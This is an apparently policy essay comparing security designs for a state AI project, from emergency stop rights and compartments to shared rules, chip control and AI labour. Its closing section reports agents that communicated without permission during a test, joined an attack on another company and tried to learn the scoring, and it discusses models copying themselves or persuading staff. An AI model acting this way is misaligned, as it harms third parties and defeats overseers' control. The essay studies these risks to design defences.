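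Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately by contacting one designated person. Keeping it stopped would require approval from increasingly senior people, and finally the project's board. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse this power and suggests requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour. If a saboteur stopped a run for one hour every week, the project would lose about 0.6 per cent of its training time, plus restart time, and managers would soon notice who was responsible. Staff could instead have to request a pause and wait for a quick review, but that might be too slow in an emergency.

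Staff could also take a technical disagreement to a three-person panel, ideally with no one from their own chain of command. A representative would speak for them so that they could remain anonymous. Contractors would have the same right. The panel would hardly slow research. American law already protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but it may be hard to prove that an untested model poses one. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone with a "reasonable belief" that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

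The plan assumes that the government has already centralised AI development. A single project can decide when to pause without worrying that a less careful company will overtake it. A project running in parallel with private labs would not have that freedom, because the labs could catch up during every pause.

### One thousand staff under two designs

Suppose a project employs 600 researchers and engineers, along with 400 other people who know none of its technical secrets. It has locked up its weights, so only insights can leak. Ten of its 200 techniques are important, and those ten are equally valuable.

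On a guarded campus, all 1,000 people need clearances, and any of the 600 technical staff can learn everything. Under the short-list design, managers protect 20 techniques, including six of the ten important ones. They divide the 20 equally among five teams of 30, and only those 150 people need clearances. The four important techniques that the managers overlooked are open to all 600 technical staff.

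One leak on the campus can expose everything. Under the short list, a researcher outside the five teams can reveal 40 per cent of the valuable knowledge, and a member of one of the teams can reveal 52 per cent.

New staff wait eight months for a clearance. If 15 per cent of technical staff leave each year and managers start looking for replacements only after they go, a tenth of the technical posts on the campus are empty at any time. Under the short list, only 2.5 per cent are empty, because most new researchers can start without a clearance.

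But the short list also creates delays after people have started. Suppose each of the 600 asks colleagues two questions a week, and one question in ten concerns something on the list and takes two days to approve. The waits add up to 240 of the 3,000 working days in a week, or 8 per cent. If people can fill half of that time with other work, the loss is 4 per cent.

| | Guarded campus | Short list |
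|---|---|---|
| People who need clearances | 1,000 | 150 |
| Valuable knowledge that one researcher can leak | 100% | 40% or 52% |
| Technical staff time lost to empty posts | 10% | 2.5% |
| Technical staff time lost waiting for answers | Almost none | 4% to 8% |

With these invented numbers, the two designs lose about the same amount of time. Managers could reduce the loss on the campus by recruiting before posts become vacant, and under the short list by having people who can approve questions quickly.

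Each leak would be smaller with the short list than with the campus, but most of the short list's researchers have no clearance. If they were more than about three times as likely to leak as cleared staff, the campus would lose less on average. Nobody has good figures for that ratio. The choice also depends on how well managers can guess which ideas will matter. If they identified only three of the ten important techniques, the short list would protect very little.

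### Security help for several labs

A government that cared about theft from any lab, not only from its own project, could protect the private labs too, hold them to the same rules, control their chips or take them over.

| Arrangement | What it protects | What it slows | Who must consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| State security services for several labs | The labs' models, research and people | Little, unless officials can delay the labs' work | Each lab |
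| The same rules for every lab above a threshold | All large domestic projects | All of them, but not foreign rivals | Congress |
| State control of computing power | The ability to train frontier models | Everyone without an allocation | The president or Congress, and allies if they share control |
| Absorption of the rivals | One organisation in place of several | The merged teams | The owners, or Congress and the courts |

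State help with security is the mildest of these arrangements. In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), the economist Sebastien Laye argues that Silicon Valley lacks experience in counterespionage and that the government should become its security partner. His model is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that supported private companies developing COVID-19 vaccines. Laye cites a workshop of six professional forecasters and five AI policy experts who doubted that the government could manage AI research directly, partly because the researchers work for private companies. He thinks this confirms that a new Manhattan Project is not feasible, but the views of eleven people are weak evidence for that conclusion.

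The NSA, in a statement quoted by Lotz, says its work with the labs lets American companies develop their technology "at full speed with confidence". Threat briefings and help with checking hardware would take little of a researcher's time.

But an agency that helps a lab can also gain power over it. DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) that the NSA has a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing models and wants access to all of them. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to probe the top models for weaknesses, so a lab that distrusts it has no equally capable federal alternative. He also says the agency holds up some unreleased models, and a lab that relied on it for protection would be in a weak position to object.

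A state AI project would make this conflict of interest worse. Officials helping to secure a private lab could see unreleased models and methods that the state's own researchers would want. The government could bar those officials from working on its project and publish how many models it had delayed and for how long. Without these safeguards, a cautious lab might accept briefings about spies but refuse to let the agency inspect its systems.

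### The same rules for every large lab

If a law required the same security from private labs and the state project, a researcher would gain less freedom by leaving one for the other. Rules that slowed both equally would also preserve any lead the state project had over the private labs, though foreign rivals would still gain on both.

Some companies support common rules. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that frontier developers secure their whole development environment against internal and external threats. Developers would publish a general description of their security, give a government agency the details on request, and test their defences regularly. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, an article in The Decoder, says they would also have to report serious security incidents within 15 days and publish a risk report at least every six months.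 Such a law would favour companies that already have strong security, because their competitors would have to spend more to comply.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would give the government a larger role. Federal agencies would sort models into hazard levels, much as they already sort nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and set safeguards for each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as Pentagon staff already do at defence contractors' factories. They could catch problems early, but they would also be new insiders. An examiner who moved between companies could learn the whole industry's secrets, so keeping each team at one company would be safer.

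Lawmakers would have to decide which labs the rules covered. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a developer could match a model at that threshold a year later with about 1.7 × 10^25 operations and escape the rules. A threshold based on what a model can do would avoid this problem, but somebody would have to test a model before the rules could apply to it.

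Enforcing a testing rule depends on having enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing office, would evaluate models before release. The office could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the office missed the evaluation deadline. With too few testers, companies could therefore release models before their evaluations were finished.

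The institute thinks that because there are only about five frontier labs, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. Five teams of 20 would need only 100 people. But the government would compete with the labs for qualified assessors, and a shortage would either weaken the rules or make everyone wait.

### State control of the chips

A government could leave the labs in private hands but control the computing power they need. It could require companies to train frontier models in secure data centres, or give the state project most of the available chips. This would slow the domestic rival much more than security rules would.

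Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes sharing that control among several democratic countries. Members would ban frontier training runs outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work. Half the computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres.

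If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the weights and give each founding member a part. Two thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. Forethought suggests nine countries, so a thief would need the parts held by at least six. This would protect stored weights well, but once the members agreed to run the model, the computers would need usable weights, and an insider at the data centre might be able to copy them.

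The kill switches would also be hard to combine with an air gap. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that an isolated data centre can't have a remote shutdown device, so even the president would have to give the order to someone on site. Each founding country could station its own representative there, but that would add more insiders.

Forethought would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, ten times as much computing power is worth about 15 months of algorithmic progress. That could make up for a 20 per cent slowdown for around six years, provided that competitors did not expand faster. A large allocation of chips could therefore offset the delay from a great deal of caution, but it would be enormously expensive.

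The proposal would need agreement from nine governments, and it is explicitly a work in progress. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough for routine decisions, but major decisions would need a two-thirds majority and the support of two thirds of the founding members. Forethought's main worries include bureaucracy and the concentration of power. More countries would also mean more people to protect from foreign spies. But Forethought argues that foreign researchers might be more willing to help if no single country would control the result, and that talented Americans might accept tougher security for the same reason.

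### Absorbing the rivals

A government that took over all the domestic labs would end the race between them. But it would also gain power over a technology that might soon affect everything else, and it would remove the people best placed to notice if it misused that power.

Forethought argued in a 2024 note that rivals matter because they have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. Without rivals, someone inside the project could more easily train a model to be secretly loyal to one person or faction. Competition also encourages companies to sell their best systems, whereas a monopoly could keep them for itself, leaving everyone else less able to resist a small group trying to take control of the state.

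Defenders of a merger can propose safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell them to the public, or banning the project from political lobbying. Hastings-Woodhouse would have Congress create a civilian board of technical experts that could block new training runs. The board would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors on site, and would need more than a simple majority to decide the most consequential questions. It would have more power than the existing safety board for American nuclear weapons facilities, whose recommendations the Energy Department must answer but may reject. The project would also prepare for an attempted coup from within.

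Forethought is not convinced by safeguards of this kind, because a government can repeal a policy more easily than it can recreate a competitor. It asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks. A board could discover that the project was ignoring them only if staff were free to report it, and strict compartments could leave each employee knowing too little to raise the alarm.

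*AI centralization and the One Ring* suggests that having several projects could remove much of the concern, but argues that if one project dominates, it would matter enormously which institution runs it. If a government mainly wants to prevent theft, common security rules for several labs would provide much of the benefit of a merger while keeping independent experts around to watch the state. This is less convincing if the government thinks competition itself will cause a disaster, since security rules don't stop companies from racing.

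### Fewer people and more agents

All these designs become easier if fewer people need to know the secrets. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development in August 2026, which suggests that AI might eventually make that possible. Researchers still supervise the work, so the figure does not mean that the company could do without a quarter of them.

Assuming each person with access to a project's secrets has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking them in a year, using AI to cut that group from 1,000 people to 200 would reduce the chance of at least one human leak from 63 to 18 per cent. The project would also need fewer clearances, so the shortage of eligible citizens would affect it less. Two hundred people could live on one campus and talk freely, so AI labour might remove much of the need for compartments.

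Supervision could limit those savings. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that if AI made research 30 times faster, people might need to spend at least 30 times as many hours reviewing it. Suppose 50 of the 200 people reviewed research full time. A 30-fold acceleration would then require 1,500 reviewers, more than the project's original staff. The project could use other AI systems for some of the checking, but people would then have to decide how far to trust those systems. Hastings-Woodhouse would instead put a hard limit on the acceleration, which would give up some of the speed that made AI labour attractive.

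AI agents that can search every compartment may also pass secrets to people not cleared to see them. Even a model with no access to the files could repeat secrets it learned in training, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want organisations to control the use of insights as training data from level 2 upwards.

Agents may also break the rules. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had communicated without permission during a cybersecurity test and that many had joined an attack on another company. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

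If a flaw leads one copy of a model to reveal a secret, it could lead the other copies to do the same, so a project can't treat 1,000 copies as 1,000 independently vetted employees. Managers could give each copy only the permissions of the person it works for, prevent copies from contacting each other, and log what they do. These measures would slow the work somewhat.

The cap on outgoing data would slow a model trying to copy itself as much as a human thief. It would do little to stop a model from persuading someone to help. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes rotating responsibility for emergency stops among senior staff and keeping whoever is on duty from interacting with the model.
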